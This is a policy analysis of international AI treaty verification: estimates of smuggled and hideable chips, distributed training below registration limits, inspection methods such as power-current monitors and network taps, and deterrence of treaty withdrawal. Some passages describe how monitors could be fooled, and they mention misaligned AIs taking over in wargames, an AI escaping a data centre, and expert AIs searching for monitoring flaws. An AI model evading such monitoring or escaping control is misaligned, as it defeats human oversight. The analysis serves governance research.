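All three plans depend on how much compute a covert project would have. MIRI guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape its treaty's search, and in the Plan A scenario a Chinese project has 500,000. No state has ever had to hide AI chips from treaty inspectors, so the closest evidence is about smugglers who hide them from American officials.

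### Chips that have already disappeared

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers still brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's. At the rate used for the smelter, 660,000 H100e could repeat Grok 4's training run in about three weeks.

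Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. On the export side, it totaled the allegations in indictments and news investigations and got about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of this. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 seem to be mostly a newer model, which makes them equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Courts have not ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

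A simplified version of the calculation shows which assumptions matter. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the Megaspeed chips reached China, along with all the chips in the smaller cases. That makes about 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median assumption is that the reports are 80% accurate, which brings the figure down to 153,000. It also assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, so the total would be

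153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e.

The answer would be about 190,000 with a detection rate of 80%, and 1.5 million with a rate of 10%. Epoch AI's simulation varies all these quantities at once and gives a median of 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI based its median detection rate partly on tax evasion, where about 25% of cases are detected, and corporate fraud, where about a third are.

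At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reselling these chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise and journalists can count them. Epoch AI assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, that each typically sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips went through them. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

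The closeness of the two results is encouraging, but ranges this wide were almost bound to overlap, and some of the same chips probably appear in both. Trade statistics have since added some independent support. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. There is much less evidence on particular shipments. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures.

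Chips smuggled into China might not stay hidden under a treaty. Their owners were hiding them from the United States and had little reason to hide them from Beijing, so China could find and declare most of them if it joined in good faith. If it joined in bad faith, these chips would be convenient to withhold, because the manufacturer's sales records show them going somewhere else.

### What China could hide from a treaty

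The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80% confidence, that a Chinese effort could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal takes effect, that China runs the effort competently, and that the United States carries out its side of Plan A competently too. It counts the chips China could get without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. American officials might still have strong suspicions, perhaps strong enough to demand an inspection.

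The group's other figures look inconsistent with this range until they are put on the same scale. Its scenario gives the covert project 500,000 H100e, a reader of the plan quoted a median of 1.5 million, and Alexander's summary says that the two countries could trace 98.5% of all chips. These can be compared using the scenario's world total of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The training times below assume that the chips run at 40% of peak speed and can all work together.

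| Figure | Share of world compute | H100e | Time for Grok 4's run | Time for 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the estimate | 0.1% | 200,000 | 72 days | 4 years |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 | 29 days | 19 months |
| Median estimate | 0.5% | 1 million | 14 days | 9.5 months |
| Median that the reader quoted | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 10 days | 6 months |
| High end of the estimate | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 5 days | 3.4 months |
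| All untraced chips | 1.5% | 3 million | 5 days | 3.2 months |

The 1.5% of chips that nobody can trace makes sense as a ceiling on how many China could hide, because it would include chips that careless owners had lost or thrown away, and China could not have all of them. Astral Codex Ten also applies the percentage to China's own chips. China has about 8% of the world's compute when the deal begins, so this gives a much smaller figure, 240,000 H100e.

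The 1.5 million figure is the number of chips the project would have before anyone looked for it, and one of the plan's authors stressed that it does not account for detection. It is exactly 0.5% of 300 million, so the group may have applied its median percentage to the chip stock at a somewhat later date. The scenario's figure of 500,000 is an assumption for one branch of the story, within the range but below the median.

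That choice makes Plan A look safer. With 500,000 H100e, the covert project has 1/200 of the compute that lawful AI research has. It would have 1/67 with 1.5 million and 1/33 with 3 million. On Larsen's best guess, an intelligence explosion that took the lawful projects one year would take the covert project about 60 years with 500,000 H100e, 26 years with 1.5 million and 15 years with 3 million. Leaked algorithms would shorten all three times.

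Epoch AI's estimate of past smuggling, 3% of the world's compute, is above the ceiling in the table. The two estimates are compatible only if China could not keep most smuggled chips hidden, or if smuggling grows more slowly than the world's stock. If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025, the 660,000 H100e smuggled by then would be 0.33% of the stock in 2029, close to the table's median. If smuggled chips instead remained 3% of the stock, China would have 6 million H100e of them in 2029. The table's estimate therefore relies on the United States enforcing its export rules much better before a treaty than it did in 2024 and 2025.

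Both estimates are about China, but the United States could cheat too. An American covert project could buy chips legally at home before the treaty began, so it would not need smugglers.

### How inspectors would look for hidden chips

A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A single site with 500,000 would need about 650 megawatts, more than half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips would need less power, but the site would still be very hard to hide. A state would have a better chance of avoiding detection if it split the chips among several smaller sites. The smallest site that can be found depends on the search method.

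An estimate of how many chips could be hidden can start with sales records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips with no known owner. Governments could trace more chips than Epoch AI because they can demand companies' private records. But inspectors would still have to check that the chips are where their buyers say they are. The Megaspeed case came to light through such a check, which compared imports with a count at the sites.

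Satellites can find large sites without anyone's help, mainly by looking for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100e could use the same cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket. One program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all of those below, but there were only four below. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their limit of 10,000 H100e relies on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies can probably find smaller sites than researchers with public images can.

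Data centres can be hard to identify from electricity records because many other buildings also use a lot of power. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. But it has between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100e, and these are hard to tell from millions of ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors would also need the local power company's records, which a government with something to hide could withhold or falsify.

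Human sources are more useful than instruments for finding small sites, because somebody has to install and repair the chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, spies, whistleblowers and interviews could be in use within a year, as they need no new technology. If each person who knew about a covert project had a 0.1% chance of reporting it in any year (an invented figure), a single site with 100 staff would have an 18% chance of exposure over two years, and a network of 625 sites with two technicians each would have a 92% chance. The real probability would depend heavily on the country, since an engineer in a police state risks much more by talking than one in California.

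Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors may also need only one thorough search, because counting chips at the factory would stop the hidden stock from growing after the treaty began.

### Training spread over many small sites

MIRI's draft requires registration only for clusters above 16 H100e. It assumes that nobody could train a large model on many smaller clusters, because ordinary internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. The draft already forbids such networks, but inspectors who found one small cluster might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger network.

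Rahman (2026) tested that assumption for MIRI with a simulator in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. In the newer methods it models, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the other sites a compressed summary of what has changed. The sites average these summaries and continue training. These methods need far less communication, but they waste some computation because the copies drift apart and averaging many of them loses information. A small site also has too little memory for a large model, so the network trains a small model for too long.

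The simulator multiplies the raw computation by a factor for each kind of waste. A network of 34 sites that carried out 2.7 × 10^25 operations would get the benefit of roughly

2.7 × 10^25 × 0.37 × 0.63 ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

in a single well-planned run. The 0.37 covers drift, averaging and compression, and the 0.63 is the penalty for a model that is too small. The table gives the cheapest networks Rahman found that pass various limits within two years, using only sites below the registration threshold. The computation in the first column already allows for drift, averaging and compression.

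| Computation (FLOP) | Limit or model of that size | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent in one well-planned run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's ban | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU rules for general-purpose AI | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | California's safety law | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

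This is a problem for a treaty that bans training at 10^24 FLOP, because a fairly small company could afford the first two networks. But between the second row and the last, the cost rises more than a hundredfold while the useful computation rises only about threefold. Rahman concludes that such networks could produce models as capable as current frontier ones, but the most expensive network in the table could do the equivalent of only 1/24 of Grok 4's training run. A state could do considerably better with larger hidden sites, since the losses grow mainly with the number of copies.

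The results are also an extrapolation, because the simulator's main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the larger networks have up to 250 times as many. The biggest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's limit. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the record at about 0.1% of frontier scale and notes that even this run used specialised AI chips. It cites an estimate from Plan A that it would take 5% to 10% of the world's ordinary phones and computers to train one frontier model. A treaty can therefore exempt home computers for now.

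A successful treaty would give covert projects more time. Developers today have little reason to let a training run last more than a few months, because a rival who started later with better chips, better methods and more money would overtake them. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth doing:

T = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending),

with each growth rate expressed as a natural logarithm per year. At present rates the sum is about 2.7, which gives four and a half months. Under the treaty, Rahman assumes that hardware improves by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%. The sum falls to about 0.5 and the longest useful run rises to two years. Inspectors would have longer to find such a run, but the project would need only about a fifth as many chips to do the same amount of training.

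MIRI has changed its draft in response. The new version also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so under the old rule an unregistered site could hold much more memory than that. The new limit cuts the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A covert network then needs about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality.

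When MIRI announced the change in April 2026, it said that the limit closed the loophole and nearly doubled the cost of evasion. Rahman's full paper, published in May, puts the increase lower, at about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP, and says that evasion would remain possible. An extra $15 million would not deter a government. The additional sites are a bigger obstacle, because each one needs chips, a building and people who might talk.

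Rahman recommends combining the memory limit with whistleblower rewards, challenge inspections and a register of chips. The register would work best if inspectors could verify each chip's location remotely. A server at a known place would send the chip a coded message, and since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds would show that the chip was no more than 300 kilometres away. Most chips now in use cannot do this, and manufacturers could not easily add the ability to them. Whistleblower rewards could start sooner. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling, and Congress could offer similar rewards for reporting forbidden training.

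Rahman rates whistleblower programmes and the chip register as highly effective against private groups. Against a government, the register gets a middling rating and whistleblower programmes a low one. The memory limit and challenge inspections get a middling rating against both private groups and governments, and monitoring internet traffic gets a very low one against both. A treaty that relied on these measures could probably keep private companies from training in secret, but intelligence agencies would have to watch the other governments.

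### Checking work at declared sites

Declared sites contain far more compute than any plausible hidden stock. In a world with 50 million H100e, a state that could misuse 1% of them undetected would have as much compute as the covert project in Plan A. Inspectors know where these chips are and can attach instruments to them, but they must determine what the chips are doing without reading the operator's trade secrets or its customers' conversations.

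A chip draws electric current differently during training than during ordinary use (inference). In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current from chips that were idle, running inference or training, using a coil that fits around a cable and needs no access to the chip's software. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to only the permitted work (idling and inference) and used it to flag anything that looked different. Inspectors using this approach would not have to guess in advance how an operator might cheat.

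The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

If a site had 10,000 chips, each with a monitor with this error rate, inspectors would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. They could deal with most of these automatically, because a frontier training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while random errors should not occur on thousands of chips at once. The error rate is also very uncertain, since it comes from a single false alarm.

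The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which inspectors would notice immediately. But if the operator was already training when the recording was made, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal. It could then miss forbidden training while raising no alarms on declared work, so inspectors would see no sign of a problem. Kimpson showed that the physical signal is good enough, which had been in doubt. The remaining problem is procedural, because inspectors would have to supervise the recording and repeat it whenever the operator installed new chips or a very different model.

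### Recording the traffic and rerunning samples

Inspectors could also check the work itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing devices called network taps on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. Each tap computes a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data even slightly. The operator keeps the data, and inspectors receive only the hashes, which they cannot use to work out the contents.

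Later the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The operator cannot substitute harmless data, because its hash would not match. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains how to check the data without revealing it. The operator loads it into a secure computer that both sides have tested, and the computer reports only what both sides have agreed to. To check inference, the computer would run the declared model on the recorded question and compare the result with the recorded answer.

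Inspectors would need to rerun only a small sample. If a share f of the records is false and they check n at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching the operator. If 0.1% are false, the same chance takes about 3,000. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so a very large site would not need many more than a small one. Two chips running the same model can get slightly different results, so the check has to allow for this without also letting a deliberate change pass.

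The equipment would be fairly cheap. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that optical taps on a data centre's internal traffic would cost 0.2% to 1.5% of the site's total cost, or $20 million to $150 million for a $10 billion site. Internal traffic is so heavy that inspectors could probably record only random samples of it.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a secure computer that both sides trust. It is a mathematical certificate that a computation was done correctly, and anyone can check it without seeing the model or the data. The operator could use one to prove that a particular answer came from a particular declared model. But making the proof takes far more compute than producing the answer. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which a good chip computes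 in under a second. Faster methods may have shortened this, but an operator could not prove everything if the proofs took even 100 times as much compute as serving its customers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore relies mainly on taps and reruns, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback that operators could use for a few samples too sensitive to load into even a secure computer.

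These systems are still at an early stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building with network taps and reruns on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A rack holds at most a few dozen chips, while Amazon's site in Indiana has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. IFP, an American think tank, recommends test sites, prize competitions and a complete data centre, built by government and industry, that outsiders can verify. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor compute without the other country's help. If a treaty took effect in early 2027, inspectors would have to begin with cameras, visits and switched-off chips, and add the better instruments as they became ready.

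### Whether checking inference is enough

Some researchers would simplify the problem by allowing declared sites to do only inference. Inspectors would not need to understand any training. They would only confirm that nearly all the data leaving a site was genuine output from a declared model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes several measures of this kind and argues that any one of them would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. One is to rerun enough outputs to ensure that less than 0.01% of the outgoing data could be anything other than genuine output. This would interfere with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes huge numbers of attempts at a task and developers train it on the successful ones, because a secret project could not get enough of those attempts out of the site.

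The essay guesses that the measures would take about a year to put in place and developers would then need at least another year to find algorithms that worked around them. Governments could use those two years to build more robust security features into chips. This is a sensible way to gain time, but the guess assumes that AI systems are not speeding up research very much, which is now doubtful.

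MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification work is more sceptical of indirect methods, which infer what chips are doing from outside signs. It warns that these methods are hard to make reliable against a determined opponent, especially as algorithms improve and developers get better at training over slow connections. It would put more effort into secure chips and other computing equipment that both sides can trust. Governments could follow both positions by starting with indirect checks and replacing them later. The positions would still conflict if secure chips arrived late, because inspectors would be relying on indirect checks just as those became less reliable.

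Accurately declared inference can also contribute to forbidden work. Rerunning a declared model can confirm that it produced an answer, but not whether the answer describes a better training algorithm or whether the customer will use it to train another model on hidden chips. To find out, inspectors would need to know something about the content, which the hashes are designed to hide. Inspectors could have an AI system inside the secure computer read the samples and report only those that looked like banned research, but both governments would have to trust its judgement.

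An inference-only rule would suit a halt like MIRI's better than it would suit Plan A. MIRI wants very little training to take place, so inspectors could treat the few approved runs as exceptions and send people to watch them. Under Plan A, companies would keep training new models below an agreed ceiling, and inspectors would have to tell permitted training runs from ones that would exceed it. A monitor like Kimpson's would flag both, because it learns to recognise idling and inference and flags everything else.

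## Whether other states would stop an overt withdrawal

When a state openly leaves a treaty, the other members know on the first day, without having to search for anything. In the earlier example, a state with 3 million H100e at declared sites sends the inspectors home. With all of those chips, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five days, or finish a run of 10^28 FLOP in a little over three months. The other members could impose sanctions, cut off its supply of chips, or sabotage or destroy its data centres. They could also give up on the treaty and race.

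### Responses short of destruction

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo expects governments to settle most disputes with ordinary pressure, such as tariffs, extra controls or leaving a country out of the next Olympics. These might persuade a government to drop a risky experiment. They are unlikely to stop a government that thinks it is three months from a superintelligence, because sanctions take years to hurt. Sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme. The UN Security Council also could not impose them on the United States or China, because both have a veto.

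Cutting off chips would take even longer to work. The departing state already has the chips for its first dangerous run, so a cut-off would affect only what it did afterwards. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, doubts that it would do even that. He notes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that within a year of new American export controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone. But making phone chips is much easier than matching Nvidia's output of AI chips, which Huawei is nowhere near doing. A cut-off could hold China back over several years, but that is too slow to decide a contest that lasts weeks.

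Sabotage can work faster, and a cyberattack might ruin a training run without killing anyone. But developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a defector that noticed the damage could restart from the last good copy. The attacker would then have to break in again, against engineers who were expecting it.

MIRI's draft treaty allows air strikes as a last resort, and an attacker could find the targets in the register of declared sites. Against the United States or China, though, this would mean bombing many sites inside a nuclear-armed country.

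The easiest response to an overt withdrawal is to resume the race. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, Russia did not try to stop it, but declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, another arms treaty. Racing lets a government keep its data centres, but it may start too late. Davidson, writing for Forethought, uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. With the compute in the Plan A scenario, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about 15 days in 2033 and 15 hours in 2040. A government that waited three days to resume would miss less than 1% of the explosion in 2030 and a fifth of it in 2033. In 2040, the explosion would be over before that government started racing.

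### Detecting the breach in time

Plan A relies instead on mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can switch off or wreck the data centres the other has built since the deal. Davidson thinks this faces three challenges: detecting a breach quickly, destroying the chips quickly, and choosing to destroy them at all.

An open withdrawal is easy to detect, but a state that wanted to win would probably not announce it until it had a head start. Davidson describes how it might disable the monitoring and begin an intelligence explosion in secret, continually copying its new models and methods to somewhere safe. Meanwhile it would prepare to defend its own data centres and to destroy its rival's as soon as anyone noticed. If the rival took several days to notice, the explosion might already be over. Even if it was only half finished, the defector would keep the copies and start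 the race to rebuild with a large lead.

Davidson is especially worried about defectors who could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring. He suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse this kind of work, but admits that this is tricky because people trying to strengthen the monitoring need to look for the same flaws.

Kokotajlo answers that the public research logs would let rivals notice a breach about as fast as anyone could. If the logs suddenly stopped, that would be a warning too. Public access does not solve the difficult case, in which a defector has learned to publish false logs.

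Governments might have more time than Davidson's figures suggest. A reader of the Forethought essay objects that some research takes a fixed time however many chips are available. Extra compute cannot shorten an experiment that has to run for a week, for example. If 5% of the original year, or 18 days, were unavoidable waiting, the explosion in 2040 would take about 19 days instead of 15 hours. The 5% is invented, but even a small amount of such waiting could give a government time to meet, decide and act.

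### Destroying the chips in time

The fastest way to stop a defector is to withhold the codes its chips need to run. If the chips needed a new code every day, they would all stop within a day. But the defector might have secretly disabled this mechanism, and its rival would discover that only when the chips kept running.

The rival would then have to send troops to the foreign sites. Davidson imagines the defector disrupting its rival's military operations and flying in soldiers to hold its data centres for a few more days, which might be all it needed. As a precaution, he suggests that a country should have no forces in or near the country that hosts its data centres.

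The arrangement gets harder with more than two leading countries. Suppose Europe caught up, and put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the others within reach of China. The United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and China might instead join Europe in an intelligence explosion.

Destroying data centres would not be enough either, because a defector that still had chip factories and billions of robots could soon replace them. Plan A would therefore also put the factories and robots in special zones that the rival could easily destroy. Davidson points out that carrying out the threat would then mean destroying most of the physical economy.

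### Choosing to do it

Davidson is most concerned that governments would be able to destroy the compute but decide not to. Suppose the United States breaks the deal. China can either destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. Destroying them would cause immediate and certain economic damage, and the United States might still keep its lead, since American companies could have copied their best models beforehand.

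Fear of retaliation supports nuclear deterrence but would weaken this arrangement, though supporters often compare the two. The United States does not attack Russia with nuclear weapons because Russia would strike back. Plan A needs China to punish the United States, and fear of retaliation would discourage China from doing so. China would also still have all its chips to protect, whereas a country that has just suffered a nuclear attack has little left to protect by holding back.

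A closer parallel is the American promise to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded West Germany. Keeping that promise would have put American cities at risk over an attack on an ally. Some allies doubted that the United States would do it, and the promise was never tested.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* also raises the problem that no radar can detect a dangerous AI project. After an overt withdrawal, everyone would know that a state had left, but governments would still depend on experts, who might disagree, to judge whether the state was about to build something catastrophic.

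China would have a further reason not to punish an American breach. In the Plan A scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. If they destroyed each other's newer data centres, only the reserves in cold storage would survive, and these are divided as compute was before the deal, with 80% American and 8% Chinese. Davidson calculates that the ratio of Chinese to American compute would fall from roughly 1:2 to 1:10. China would therefore lose about four-fifths of its relative strength in compute, although it would keep the algorithms it had learned and probably the chip technology. The United States would gain relative strength by punishing a Chinese breach, so the threat of punishment is least believable against the country with the most compute.

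Negotiators could reduce this problem by giving China a larger reserve, but the United States would then have less reason to sign. Kokotajlo reassures Americans that their country would keep its lead in compute throughout Plan A.

A simple calculation shows how the three challenges combine. Let c be what a government would lose by carrying out the threat, as a share of what it would lose if the defector's project ended in disaster. Let s be the chance that destruction works. Carrying out the threat makes sense only if the government thinks the chance of disaster is greater than c ÷ s. The table uses invented values.

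| Cost of carrying out the threat (c) | Needed chance of disaster if destruction works 90% of the time | Needed chance of disaster if destruction works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 10% |
| 20% | 22% | 40% |
| 50% | 56% | 100% |

Early in the deal, when the economy depends less on AI, a government might act on a fairly small risk. Once the threat also covers factories and robots, the government might need to be almost certain of disaster before acting. Slow detection and well-defended sites make this worse because they make destruction less likely to work.

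### The AI Futures Project's reply

Kokotajlo accepts that the costs would be huge and wants destruction to be a last resort. He has also described how the threat might fail. In his scenario, several years into the deal, the United States elects a president who is very enthusiastic about AI. Alignment researchers have made real progress, and some American companies say they can now build a superintelligence safely. China, Russia and European countries are not convinced, but they think things will probably be fine and don't want to wreck their economies over an unlikely disaster. The United States calls their bluff and goes ahead.

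He considers this much better than the present race, since the world would have had several extra years to study the problem and foreign governments would have judged the risk fairly low. This is a reasonable defence of the deal, but it greatly weakens the threat to stop a withdrawal. Governments that put the chance of disaster at 10% might rationally do nothing, yet Scher and colleagues consider that level of risk enough to justify halting AI altogether.

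Davidson mentions a possible fix, in which very reliable AI systems would bomb the data centres when they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone could intervene. It would also be hard to reconcile with the view, reportedly shared by Trump and Xi, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

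### Deterrence without a treaty

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would try to stop any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, with methods ranging from secretly degrading its training runs to bombing its data centres. They thought this already described the situation between the leading powers, because data centres are fairly easy to attack. One of their premises, as Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is that the first country to build a superintelligence could dominate the others. If they are right, a state that left a treaty would still face sabotage, because its rivals' reasons for stopping it never depended on the treaty.

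MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees that states will not ignore a rival's AI development, but doubts that the threat of attack would reliably deter anyone. It is unclear how much AI development should provoke an attack, and hard to monitor whether a rival has reached that point. Sabotage might also fail to prevent progress. Because the stakes and the uncertainty are so high, a government could quickly change its mind about attacking. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal acknowledges.

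A treaty would make a departing member easier to sabotage than a rival that had never joined. A training threshold gives other states a definite limit to enforce, and until the inspectors leave, those states know where the chips are and what the chips are running. However, the treaty would not make sabotage any more likely to stop a determined state for long.

The threat also works only if the right people believe it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that, as with nuclear weapons, there may always be someone who has not heard what the other side considers a reason to attack. Even if deterrence held for several years, it could make AI more dangerous, because each country would want AI systems that strongly favoured its own interests while policing its rivals, and those systems might be more likely to be misaligned. But the paper notes that an open race also raises the risk of escalation,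 so these problems do not show that deterrence is worse than no restraint.

Wildeford and two co-authors doubt that governments would have the foresight to consider such aggressive measures. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and a co-author reply that spies and military hackers need little encouragement, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is already their job. They also think it safest to assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to these issues as American ones. This is good evidence that states would prepare for sabotage, but much weaker evidence that a president would order it, knowing that the other side had prepared too.

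Political scientists at RAND, an American think tank, object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and his co-author answer in AI Frontiers that it is self-defence, because a bid for dominance through superintelligence should be regarded as a possible act of war. Under a treaty, a state could at least point to a broken rule before attacking, while a state acting alone would have to persuade others that it was not the aggressor.

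Other RAND researchers propose reducing the need to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) seeks to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War. If governments expected to survive a rival's breakthrough, they would be under less pressure to act within days of a withdrawal. But such resilience would do little against a superintelligence that nobody could control.

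### The political case against relying on a treaty

Friedman argues that even perfect verification would leave the main political problem unsolved. Inspectors can find out whether a state has broken a rule, but their findings give the state no reason to keep accepting the rule as technology and the balance of power change. Two countries can both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about which of them should have the better AI.

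Plan A would attract China by giving it access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to contain China. Friedman doubts that a compromise between the two always exists. Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. The same disagreement could return years after the signing if one side concluded that the deal was helping the other more.

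Neither government can bind its successors. A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to join a treaty, but George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking Congress. Friedman also notes that private companies own the laboratories and data centres and could challenge the government in court. These obstacles would make it hard for a president to carry out Plan A, but would do much less to stop the next president from abandoning it. In China, the Communist Party would struggle to convince foreigners that it had limited its own freedom of action.

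The AI Futures Project has seen this problem in the roughly 100 exercises it has run, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already wanting a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in one recent game, governments limited compute without looking closely at what companies were doing with it, and alignment researchers made little progress. After a couple of years a new administration removed the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls that something like this happened about twice. The players were only imagining what governments would do, so the exercises are weak evidence of how likely this is, but they do show that people who start with a deal can quickly find a believable way for it to end.

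Amir thinks governments should therefore focus on restraints that do not depend on trust. His examples are a requirement that a human authorise any use of lethal force, and direct lines between governments for emergencies involving automated systems. A country would benefit from these even if its rivals ignored them, since no government wants its own weapons to start a war by accident. A direct line could also stop a government from mistaking a sensor failure for a withdrawal. But neither measure would limit how much AI anyone trained.

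### What supporters answer

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies that people who think America or China would never agree should look for an alternative. He does not endorse the plan as written, but he argues that political ideas often look hopelessly naive until the reasons for them become compelling. The US government's response to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. Kokotajlo similarly thinks that people in Washington are good at judging what is politically possible now but bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years.

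This is a fair reply to the claim that governments would never sign. It is less useful for judging whether they would stay in the treaty, because opinion can change in both directions. In the group's exercises, leaders often reversed course after a frightening incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but usually too late.

Supporters also argue that a treaty could be useful even if imperfect. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Plan A, thinks verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves, and that governments could build on a poorly executed version. Friedman, too, would support a more gradual approach that starts with narrow obligations and limited inspections, uses concessions that governments can reverse, and has a third party settle disputes.

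Both sides see a role for domestic law. Friedman wants legislation that could survive a change of leadership. Kokotajlo suggests a legal framework for regulating AI in which a congressional committee or the Supreme Court would oversee the president's decisions. If that law also required Congress to consent before the country left the treaty, a new president could not quickly end American compliance. A similar check would be harder to create in China, where the Party controls the legislature and the courts.

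## How the date of a pause changes both threats

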